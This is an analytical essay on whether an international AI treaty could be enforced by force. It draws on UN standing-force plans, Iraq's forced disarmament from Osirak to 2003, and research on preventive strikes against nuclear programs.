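Many of these plans ran into the problem of whether disarmament or the international force should come first. Countries would not disarm before the force existed, because they would have nothing to protect them. They also would not create a powerful force first, because other members might outvote them and send it against them.

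Clark and Sohn sensibly proposed doing both gradually. Each country would cut its forces by a tenth of the original total every year, while the Peace Force grew at the same rate. A rough calculation shows how this would have worked. It assumes that disarmament began at about 1960 strengths, with 2.5 million Americans and 3.6 million Soviets under arms, and that the full-time Peace Force grew to its maximum size. It leaves out police, reserves and nuclear weapons.

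| Years of disarmament | US forces | Soviet forces | UN Peace Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500,000 | 3,600,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 1,250,000 | 1,800,000 | 300,000 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 720,000 | 480,000 |
| 9 | 250,000 | 360,000 | 540,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 600,000 |

For the first eight years, the Peace Force would be smaller than either superpower's forces and could not compel either to keep its promises. During the ninth year it would overtake both. A Soviet government that distrusted the UN majority would have a strong reason to stop disarming in the eighth year, while it could still defend itself. The Americans could foresee this and might stop in the seventh, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier year. Gradual disarmament makes each step smaller, but a great power would still eventually become weaker than the institution it had created.

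An AI treaty could avoid this problem, since governments can limit AI training without giving up their armies. But the United States and China would then remain far stronger than any force the treaty created. In the plans of Davies, Clark and Sohn, and the State Department, an international force could prevail against a great power only because that power would already have disarmed.

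## Why does the United Nations have no standing forces?

The founders of the United Nations did not want it to have its own army. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where governments completed the UN Charter, Brazil's delegate praised President Franklin Roosevelt for opposing a "super state" with its own police powers (del Valle, 2021, *The Expected Combat Role of the United Nations Military Forces*). The great powers were to keep their forces and sign agreements to lend some of them to the Security Council, but they have never signed one.

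### What the Charter planned

Under Article 43 of the Charter, every member agrees to provide the Security Council with armed forces, facilities and rights of passage "on its call". The details depend on agreements that the Council was supposed to negotiate "as soon as possible". Each agreement would set the number and type of troops a state would provide, how ready they had to be and roughly where they would be stationed. The state would then ratify it under its own constitution.

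According to *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024), a state outside the Security Council could take part in the Council's decisions on how to use that state's troops. Members would keep air units immediately available for emergencies. A Military Staff Committee, made up of the five permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives, would help plan operations and give the forces strategic direction. The Charter put off the question of who would command the forces.

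These would not strictly have been standing forces, because the soldiers would have stayed in their national armies until the Council called them, but governments would have promised the troops in advance. Luxembourg's foreign minister told the conference that the League of Nations had been born "without shield or sword". Del Valle finds that delegates generally expected the UN's forces to fight if other means failed, without the consent of the country they entered. Armed enforcement of an AI limit would also require forces that could enter a country and fight without its consent.

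Nobody planned to use these forces against a great power. Hill notes in *The Military Staff Committee*, a history written for a campaign group, that planners expected the veto to rule out any operation that amounted to a war between great powers.

### What the generals agreed in 1947

The Military Staff Committee delivered 41 proposals on 30 April 1947, and the five powers agreed on 25 of them. The United Nations' *Article 43*, an official record of how the Security Council has applied that article, reproduces all 41.

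They agreed that the Council should use force only where sanctions were inadequate and, whenever possible, early enough to "forestall" a breach of the peace. The permanent members would supply most of the troops at first, from their best units. Poorer countries could offer facilities instead. The contingents would answer to their own governments until the Council called them. Even then, they would keep their national commanders, who could contact their governments directly "on all matters" and so could have asked them for instructions when they disagreed with a UN order.

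The main disagreements set the Soviet Union against the other four:

| Question | China, France, Britain and the United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| How much each permanent member contributes | Comparable amounts overall, in different mixes of land, sea and air forces | Equal strength and composition, with exceptions if the Council agreed |
| Where the troops wait | Wherever a state has a legal right to keep them (France wanted a list of permitted areas) | At home, except in former enemy countries |
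| Whether members must open their bases | Yes, though France wanted separate agreements on the details | Only "assistance and facilities" named in specific agreements |
| When troops leave after an operation | As soon as possible, on dates the Council sets | Within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decides otherwise |

According to Hill, the Soviet Union insisted on identical contributions mainly because it lacked some kinds of equipment, such as aircraft carriers. Strict equality would have kept American carriers out of the force. The United States replied that a rule of equality would make it harder to get contributions from smaller countries, which could never match a great power. Levin adds that the Soviet Union feared encirclement if UN contingents could wait at overseas bases. That fear was reasonable, since the United States and Britain had such bases around the world and the Soviet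 Union had few.

The dispute over withdrawal was about the veto. The majority's text would have let a permanent member keep troops in a country by vetoing every proposed departure date, while the Soviet text would have let it make them leave on schedule by vetoing an extension. An AI treaty that allowed inspectors or soldiers into a country would also have to settle whether they stay or leave when there is no agreement.

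Other disagreements did not follow Cold War lines. France and China wanted the right to take back their troops for self-defense or in a national emergency. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States refused, since a government could always claim an emergency when it wanted to break its promise.

### How large the force would have been

In June 1947, the Council asked for rough totals. The Harvard Crimson's *House Passes Legislation Enabling Hawaii To Form Constitution, Become the 49th State*, a news page that also covered the UN talks, printed the replies. The figures are for the whole UN force, not each country's share.

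| | United States | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1,250 | 600 | 775 |
| Fighters | 2,250 | 400 | 300 |
| Other aircraft | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Army divisions | 20 | 8 to 12 | 16 |
| Battleships | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Aircraft carriers | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Cruisers | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Destroyers | 84 | 24 | 18 to 24 |
| Submarines | 90 | 12 | 12 |

China supported the British figures. The Soviet Union gave no figures at that stage, arguing that the Council had to settle the principles first, but it submitted an estimate in July.

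An American division had about 14,000 soldiers, so even the American plan provided only about 280,000 soldiers, not counting supporting troops, while the Soviet Union had nearly three million people under arms. The force could have defeated a small or medium-sized aggressor, which was all its designers wanted.

### Why the talks stopped in 1948

The Council provisionally approved the agreed articles that summer, then turned to the disputed ones. It failed to agree on the first one it took up, which concerned the permanent members' contributions, and never discussed the rest. It last debated the report on 15 July 1947.

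The Committee spent another year trying to reconcile the estimates. Its Soviet chairman, Vasiliev (1948), then told the Council in *Letter Dated 2 July 1948 from the Chairman* that the Committee could make no further progress until the Council resolved the dispute over principles. The Council had originally asked the Committee, its military advisers, for those principles. Soviet forces had begun blockading West Berlin eight days before the letter, so neither body was likely to reach agreement.

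American officers had their own doubts about the plan. *Proposed U.S. Contribution to the United Nations Security Forces* (Ridgway, 1947), a secret memorandum by the US Army's representative on the Committee, recommended contributing two divisions, or 50,000 to 60,000 soldiers. This was not especially small, since each permanent member would have owed fewer than three divisions if together they had supplied two-thirds of a 20-division force in equal shares. But Ridgway wanted the contingent as small as American prestige and military needs allowed, because once the Council had called it up, the United States could not use it elsewhere "even though National interests might so require". He also feared that a Russian commander would waste American lives. A separate American corps under a senior American general would reduce that risk.

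The Military Staff Committee has never directed any troops, though it still meets at least every two weeks. Levin counts 33 meetings in 2023, mostly to review peacekeeping missions.

### Later attempts to create a force

In November 1950, the Uniting for Peace resolution recommended that every country keep units ready for the UN within its own army. Few countries offered anything definite. Most other proposals from officials and campaigners have been for smaller forces.

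In June 1948, Trygve Lie, the first UN secretary-general, proposed a UN Guard of 1,000 to 5,000 people whom he would recruit himself. They would protect UN missions and watch over truces, and he stressed that they would not be a striking force. After assassins killed the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem that September, Lie cut the proposed guard to 800. The Soviet Union objected that only the Security Council could create an armed force, and Western governments showed little enthusiasm. In 1949 the General Assembly approved a Field Service of about 300 people, who drove vehicles, ran radios and guarded buildings.

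In *An Agenda for Peace* (1992), with the Cold War over, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali asked the Security Council to negotiate the Article 43 agreements at last. He also wanted "peace-enforcement units", more heavily armed than peacekeepers, that could restore a broken ceasefire. He admitted that Article 43 forces might never match a major army with sophisticated weapons. Levin finds that Russia and at least five other states supported implementing Article 43, but the United States and Britain did not publicly support it. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. They were under American command, but many in Congress blamed the UN. President Bill Clinton's peacekeeping policy of May 1994 rejected a standing UN army and any advance commitment of particular American units.

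Brian Urquhart, a retired official who had helped organize the UN's first peacekeeping force, proposed in 1993 that the UN directly recruit about 5,000 volunteers as light infantry. Governments would then not have to risk their own soldiers in distant wars. He put the cost at roughly $380 million a year. The permanent members did not take up the idea, which would have required them to decide who would rescue the volunteers if a mission went badly.

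Denmark and six other countries founded the Stand-by High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG) in 1996. It was meant to deploy 4,000 to 5,000 soldiers within 30 days, but each government could refuse any mission. Part of the brigade went to the border between Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, and it later supplied mainly planners and headquarters staff. By then its members were sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq and preparing others for NATO and the European Union. They closed the brigade in 2009.

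**A UN emergency service.** In 2006, a group of academics and campaigners proposed a UN Emergency Peace Service of 12,000 to 18,000 soldiers, police and civilians to respond to genocide and similar crimes. They estimated it would cost $2 billion to set up and $900 million a year to run. Some members of the US Congress supported a resolution in favor of the proposal, but no major government adopted it.

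The UN also keeps lists of units that governments say they might lend. In May 1994, during the genocide in Rwanda, it asked for troops to reinforce its mission there. None of the 19 governments then on the list agreed to send any.

### What replaced standing forces

For most missions, the UN now relies on peacekeepers whom governments volunteer for each operation. They normally deploy with the consent of the parties and use little force beyond self-defense. If a party withdraws its consent, they may have to leave. In May 1967, Egypt told the UN force on its territory to leave, and within three weeks Egypt and Israel were at war. Peacekeepers could guard a data center that a government had agreed to close, but they would be of little use in closing one that it wanted to keep open.

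The Soviet Union refused to pay for the early UN missions in Egypt and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the Congo mission. The Soviet Union argued that the UN could not run such operations without Article 43 agreements. In its *Certain Expenses* opinion of July 1962, the International Court of Justice advised by nine votes to five that members had to share the costs. It held that Article 43 did not apply, because neither mission was enforcement against a state. More broadly, it said the Charter had not left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation" when no agreements existed. The opinion therefore allowed the UN to act without waiting for Article 43 agreements, but it did not address whether a coalition could go to war. The legal case for a coalition war rests mainly on Articles 42 and 48 of the Charter and on the Council's later practice.

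That practice began in Korea in 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, so it could not veto a response when North Korea invaded the South. The Council recommended that members help South Korea and put their forces under American command. The United States and 15 other countries sent combat troops, who fought under the UN flag, but their commander took orders from Washington. Ridgway, who took over that command in 1951, did not serve under a Russian general.

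Levin counts three cases in which the Security Council authorized a coalition to enforce peace: Korea, Kuwait (against Iraq, in 1990) and Libya in 2011. That count is narrow, since the Council also allowed willing states to use force in Somalia, Haiti and East Timor.

A coalition can act quickly if its members want to. French aircraft attacked Libyan forces two days after the Council authorized force to protect civilians. A strike on a data center could be equally quick, so an AI treaty could be enforced before a deadline without standing forces, provided that a state with suitable aircraft was willing to use them.

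Stopping the coalition can be harder. In Libya, the coalition bombed for seven months, until the government had fallen, although Russia and China complained that it had exceeded its authority. Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed any resolution to end the operation. If the Council authorizes force against an AI project, it could reduce this problem by making its permission expire after a few weeks.

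### Cold War, cost or control?

Cold War rivalry explains much of the failure in 1947 and 1948, since the disputes over bases, equal contributions and withdrawal make most sense between countries that expected to be enemies. But the rivalry does not explain why nobody signed an agreement after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russia was the permanent member most in favor. During the Gulf War, the United States opposed putting allied forces under the Military Staff Committee, even though Moscow was cooperating against Iraq.

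Cost is a weaker explanation. Urquhart's force would have cost about as much in a year as the United States spent on its military every half day in 1993. Governments rejected even very cheap forces like this, although they also resent UN bills, and a force able to fight a great power would have been enormously expensive. When the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN missions in the 1960s, they were largely disputing who had the right to order them.

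Levin cites the historian Jonathan Soffer for another explanation, that governments did not want to surrender control of their forces. This fits the evidence best, because it accounts for Ridgway's memorandum, the French and Chinese demand for an emergency exit, the American position after 1990, and governments' willingness to send many thousands of peacekeepers abroad while refusing to promise them in advance. Still, reluctance could explain almost any failed plan, and governments had only a few years to change their minds between the end of the Cold War and the battle in Mogadishu.

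Levin thinks Article 43 remains in force and that the Council could open negotiations by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto. If so, nine Council members could start the process. But they could not make the United States or China sign an agreement, and either country could still veto the use of the resulting force. An AI agency that wanted bombers committed to it in advance would be asking the United States and China each to promise aircraft for targets that the other had helped to choose.

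## What did the forced disarmament of Iraq show?

Between 1979 and 2003, other countries used against Iraq nearly every measure that enforcing an AI treaty might involve: sabotage, an airstrike, sanctions, inspections and finally an invasion. The Security Council had no troops of its own, so it depended on a few governments, above all the United States, to supply the force. Iraq no longer had significant nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by the time the United States and Britain invaded to disarm it.

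### The raid on Osirak

In the mid-1970s, Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect the reactor. French technicians were also due to work there until 1989. But in 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

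Israel failed to talk France out of the sale. In April 1979, Israeli agents damaged the reactor core in a French warehouse, and they may also have murdered three engineers who worked on the project. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s dropped sixteen 2,000-pound bombs on the nearly completed reactor, according to *Before Attacking Iran, Israel Should Learn from Its 1981 Strike on Iraq* (2012), from the Washington think tank CNAS. The raid took less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, as Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, wanted to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have released radioactive material.

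Twelve days later, the UN Security Council condemned the raid by 15 votes to none, with the United States in favor. *Resolution 487* (1981) called the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole system of nuclear inspection. The IAEA had testified that Iraq was meeting its obligations, while Israel had never joined the treaty. The Council asked Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors and found that Iraq deserved redress, but it imposed no penalty. A government deciding whether to join an AI treaty might well notice that inspection had not protected Iraq from attack.

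### Did the raid delay Iraq's bomb?

The answer depends partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. The political scientist Dan Reiter collected the estimates below in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). He notes that even the most sophisticated small bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. The last column divides that amount by each estimate.

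| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

All these figures assume that nobody would have noticed. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used far more fuel than research required, and France supplied the fuel. Reiter concludes that the French or the inspectors would probably have caught them and that France would have cut off the supply.

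Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, was among those who thought Iraq could cheat, for example by keeping inspectors out on a pretext. Iraq did keep them out for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980. But French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

After the Israeli raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and put him to work on a secret bomb. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that Iraq could learn how to deceive the inspectors. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

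Those larger numbers resemble what outsiders estimated in 1991. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the inspector David Kay told the US Senate that year that the program had about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The larger numbers therefore reflect ten years of growth, and the raid may not have caused all of it. Iraq was fighting Iran for most of that time and had other reasons to want a bomb.

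*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources to show that Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. Even so, by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to learn skills for a later reactor that inspectors would not see, so Israel was right that Saddam had nuclear ambitions but wrong about Osirak's role in them.

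Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Tamsett credits the raid, arguing that it made Iraq switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved very hard. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the war, thanked the pilots, and Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing."

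Reiter argues against Tamsett that inspectors would have closed off the plutonium path anyway, and that in 1991 Iraq still had not worked out how to build the rest of the bomb. This seems the stronger argument, though we can't know what would have happened without the raid. Even on Tamsett's account, the outcome depended on Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait in August 1990, which brought a war and inspectors. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, so if Saddam had waited, people might now remember the raid as the start of Iraq's nuclear arsenal.

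The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) reports that in a secret assessment of August 1981, two months after the raid, US State Department analysts judged that it might have done more harm than good and predicted years of evasion. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this kind of result the "preventive war paradox", in which a strike succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

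Israel destroyed a reactor that French technicians and the IAEA had been watching, and Iraq replaced it with secret sites that nobody was watching. Bombing a declared data center could likewise drive AI work into hidden sites if the owner still had chips or could get more. A strike on a hidden cluster would sacrifice less oversight, since inspectors would not have been watching it.

### What the inspectors destroyed

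In November 1990, the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorized states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area. A US-led coalition did so early the next year and also bombed Iraq's nuclear program. Its target list at the start of the air war included two nuclear sites, but inspectors later identified more than 20. Bennett Ramberg concludes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that the bombing missed significant parts of the program because the coalition did not know about them, and that inspectors had to destroy the rest.

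The inspectors' authority came from Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its material for nuclear weapons, and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Until it complied, other countries could not buy its oil. The IAEA took charge of nuclear disarmament, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the other weapons.

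UNSCOM had powers that no arms inspectors had held since the Allies disarmed Germany after the First World War. Its teams could go anywhere without notice, copy documents, take samples and question staff. They flew their own helicopters over Iraq and used an American U-2 spy plane. They later installed cameras at sites that Iraq might use to rearm.

Iraq tested these powers at once. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks. The trucks held parts of machines for enriching uranium with giant magnets. The United States had abandoned this method soon after 1945, and Western analysts had not thought to look for it. That September, Iraqi troops held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors had found papers proving that Iraq was designing a bomb. Iraq let them leave with the papers after the Council backed them.

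By 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tons of chemical agents, and Iraq's main biological weapons plant. The IAEA had shipped out the last of Iraq's weapons-grade uranium in 1994. On these figures alone, the inspectors did far more to disarm Iraq than the bombers had.

The inspectors were less successful at proving that disarmament was complete. In the summer of 1991, Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons, leaving few reliable records. It admitted this in 1992, and the inspectors then had to dig up fragments and count them. They eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, but they could not account for chemicals that Iraq had poured into the ground.

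Iraq also went on lying. It denied making biological weapons until July 1995, after UNSCOM had traced imports of about 40 tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than Iraqi hospitals could use. In August, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had directed the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted much more and led inspectors to a chicken farm that held hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, which it claimed Kamel had hidden.

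Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. He was largely right, but the inspectors could not confirm it, and they had just learned how much Iraq had concealed. Iraq told more of the truth after his defection, but this made it less credible. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the official 2004 American report on Iraq's weapons, the UN became more wary of Iraqi admissions after the defection and made its inspections more intrusive.

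Threats of force helped inspectors gain access. Iraq accepted their helicopters in 1991 after President George H. W. Bush threatened to send warplanes to escort them. In January 1993 it refused to guarantee the safety of UN flights, then relented after American, British and French air raids. In February 1998, with American and British forces gathering nearby, it agreed to open Saddam's palaces to inspectors. Each concession was limited, and Iraq usually started another dispute within months.

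Sanctions probably mattered more than these threats. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes ending the sanctions and staying in power as Saddam's main goals from 1991 to 2003. It finds that he held back from restarting weapons programs partly because getting caught would have kept the sanctions in place. But by the end of 1999, the sanctions were close to collapse. Iraq collected about $11 billion in violation of them, mostly through trade deals with other governments, and used oil to court members of the Security Council.

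### Spying and the end of UNSCOM

The UN has no intelligence service, so UNSCOM borrowed experts and equipment from governments. From 1996 its inspectors listened to the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that seemed to be hiding weapons and documents. The same units guarded Saddam, and UNSCOM needed American help to decode the recordings, so the United States, which wanted him gone, learned about his personal security. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that the United States had also hidden its own listening equipment in UNSCOM's camera network without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

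For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports proved it partly right. But Iraq had been hiding weapons since 1991, well before this eavesdropping began, so the eavesdropping did not excuse that earlier concealment.

The United States had also weakened Iraq's main reason to cooperate. In March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998, Clinton signed a law that made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM the same day. It backed down two weeks later, when American bombers were already in the air.

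On 15 December, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his inspectors, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Only about a dozen of the roughly 100 targets were plants suspected of making banned weapons or missiles. Many others belonged to Saddam's guards and security services, which made it look as if the inspectors had helped choose the targets.

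The bombing punished Iraq for obstructing inspections, but it also ended them for almost four years, and UNSCOM never returned. During that time, Iraq bought more missile parts and designed missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometers, though it never produced them.

The same conflict of interest would arise under MIRI's draft treaty, since American inspectors would visit Chinese data centers and Chinese inspectors would visit American ones. An inspector who verifies a site's power supply and cooling also learns what to bomb. Inspectors who work only for the treaty body would reduce the problem, and the Security Council tried this with UNSCOM's successor. But inspectors cut off from national intelligence services would have more trouble locating a hidden cluster.

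### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

In December 1999, the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were UN employees. Iraq refused to admit them until September 2002, when President George W. Bush was openly preparing for war. Charles Duelfer, who directed the American search for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, concluded that Saddam gave in because of the huge military buildup around him, according to The Independent. This is probably the clearest case of a threat of force getting inspectors back into a country.

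On 8 November 2002, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. It declared Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it "a final opportunity" to comply, and recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences". Iraq had 30 days to declare everything it had. Inspectors could enter any site at once, including the palaces, and could interview anyone in private.

UNMOVIC began work on 27 November. In less than four months it carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had seen before. It found a few empty chemical warheads and no stockpiles. It also ruled that a new Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the 150-kilometer limit, and Iraq destroyed 72 of these missiles under supervision. The IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries.

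On 7 March 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Council that the remaining questions would take months to settle rather than weeks or years. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later.

When inspectors found no weapons, officials should have become less sure that Iraq had them. How much less sure depended on how good they thought the inspectors were. Suppose an official was 90 percent sure that Iraq had hidden stockpiles and thought the inspectors had a 70 percent chance of finding any that existed. After they found none, the official's estimate should have fallen to 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1), or about 73 percent. If another year of searching had raised the overall chance of discovery to 95 percent and inspectors had still found nothing, the estimate should have fallen to about 31 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more time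 was valuable even to someone who deeply distrusted Saddam.

Giving inspectors more time is less helpful with AI. It would have been hard for Iraq to build a bomb while inspectors searched its factories, but a hidden data center can keep training a model throughout the search. Governments that suspected one would have a better reason not to wait than those that invaded Iraq, though their evidence might be no better.

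### How a 1990 resolution justified a war in 2003

The United States and Britain failed to win a Security Council majority for a new resolution authorizing force. The British government instead argued that it already had permission. The argument ran as follows:

1. In Resolution 678, the Council authorized force to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area.
2. In Resolution 687, it suspended that authority on condition that Iraq disarmed.
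3. A serious enough breach of the condition would revive the authority.
4. In Resolution 1441, the Council found such a breach and gave Iraq one last chance.
5. Iraq failed to take it, so states could use force without another vote.

Britain had already relied on revived authority for the bombings of 1993 and 1998 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2016), but using it for an invasion stretched it much further. The Council had authorized the 1991 war to reverse Iraq's conquest of Kuwait, and in Resolution 687 it had kept the decision on further steps for itself. When it adopted Resolution 1441, the American ambassador assured other members that the text contained no "automaticity" about the use of force, but he also insisted that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions.

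Each side could claim that Resolution 1441 supported its position because the text was deliberately ambiguous. The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation chaired by John Chilcot, found that the drafters had used this ambiguity to win a unanimous vote. They left open how serious Iraq's failure to comply had to be to count as a material breach, who would decide that a breach had happened, and whether the Security Council would have to vote again.

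Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, wrote on 7 March 2003 that the safest course was a second resolution. He thought there was a reasonable case that the UN's earlier authorization of force had revived, but he was not confident that a court would agree. Pressed for a clearer answer, he decided on 13 March that the "better view" was that the war would be lawful, according to Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*. Just Security reports that Chilcot found senior members of the government never received a proper explanation of the legal advice.

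Chilcot left the question of the war's legality to an international court, but he called how the government reached its legal view "far from satisfactory", according to JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016). He concluded that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003 and that Britain had presented its intelligence on Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. The Independent's *Chilcot report* quotes his judgment that Britain was "undermining" the Security Council's authority while claiming to uphold it.

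Resolution 678 had no end date, and the United States or Britain could have vetoed any attempt to repeal it, so the veto protected governments that wanted to use an old permission, as it later did in Libya. An AI treaty that permitted strikes could avoid part of the problem by requiring a new vote for each strike. MIRI's draft instead gives members a permission that never expires and lets each of them judge whether someone has broken the rules.

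### A country that wanted to look armed

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons, and it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, describes its work in *Finding the Truth*. All its reports concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD*. *Regime Strategic Intent* says Iraq's capability was essentially destroyed in 1991. Soldiers later found several thousand chemical munitions, many of them corroded, but Iraq had made them before 1991 and they were not evidence of an active program.

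President Bush still defended the war. He claimed, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, that Saddam had kept "the knowledge, the materials, the means and the intent" to produce weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam hoped to rebuild his programs after sanctions ended, although he had no written plan and no staff assigned to the task. This finding is a good argument for keeping inspectors in Iraq for many years, but it does not justify the invasion Bush had proposed, which was meant to remove weapons that Iraq supposedly already had.

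Saddam could have avoided the war by proving that he was disarmed. Duelfer attributes his failure to do so to concern about Iran. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had saved him in the war with Iran in the 1980s, and that fear of them had kept the Americans from marching on Baghdad in 1991. According to the Acronym Institute, he told his interrogator that he had left it unclear whether he still had such weapons to deter Iran.

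He therefore needed the Security Council to believe that he had no weapons while Iran suspected that he did. This could not work for long, because Iran could also read the inspectors' reports, and any evidence good enough to satisfy the Council would have shown Iran that Iraq was weak. Iraq's best course was to cooperate enough to erode support for sanctions while leaving some doubt about its weapons, which is roughly what it did in the 1990s. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government was no longer willing to accept that doubt.

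Bluffing defeats verification because it makes an unarmed state behave like an armed one. Inspectors usually treat a locked door or a missing file as a sign of guilt, but Iraq also had other reasons to obstruct them. It wanted to hide its weakness, protect Saddam from assassination, and conceal its earlier lies. It had also disguised the traces it knew inspectors would look for. By 2003 its obstruction was weak evidence of whether it had weapons, yet many governments still took it as proof.

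Duelfer's account relies heavily on what prisoners said. *Regime Strategic Intent* acknowledges that many of them feared prosecution and tried to blame people who were dead or had escaped. Saddam also had a personal reason to describe his failure to satisfy the inspectors as clever strategy. But the account fits how he behaved and explains why he took risks over weapons he did not have.

An AI treaty could face the same problem. A government that had shut down its secret cluster might want its rivals to believe that it still had a powerful model in reserve, and so make little effort to prove otherwise. Chips are easier to account for than chemicals poured into the ground, because each has a serial number and inspectors can watch it being shredded. A trained model is far harder to account for, because it is a file and even an honest government could not fully prove that it had deleted every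 copy.

Iraq's disarmament supports the case for armed enforcement more than its reputation suggests. Intrusive inspections, backed by sanctions and a real threat of force, removed most of Iraq's banned weapons and helped push it to destroy others. Iraq never rebuilt its stockpiles, even in the four years without inspectors. But the governments that supplied the force did not know they had succeeded. They had not agreed on when Iraq had done enough, and the United States wanted Saddam gone whether he disarmed or not. An AI treaty would need to define compliance in advance and guarantee that sanctions end when a state complies. Otherwise a government that gives up its chips would have to trust rivals who might attack it anyway.

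## Against which states have preventive strikes been used, and did they work?

States have bombed the nuclear programs of four other countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. None of the four had a nuclear weapon at the time. Iraq also fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they missed by a long way. American leaders considered attacking the nuclear programs of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, but decided against it each time. If strength protected those three, a limit on AI would probably be harder to enforce against the countries with the most computing power, which are also among the hardest to attack.

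### What predicts an attack

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied every attack they could find between 1941 and 2000 on the nuclear sites of countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), also covers attacks that governments seriously considered but dropped. They used a statistical model to test which features of two countries made one more likely to attack the other's nuclear sites, or to seriously consider it.

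Past violence between the two countries, opposed foreign policies, and a highly authoritarian government in the target country each made a preventive strike more likely. The estimate for past violence was 2.845 (standard error 1.006). If past violence made no difference, a result that far from zero would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Another team reran the original code on the original data in 2020 and got the same numbers. That rules out a calculation error, but the analysis still depends on a small number of attacks.

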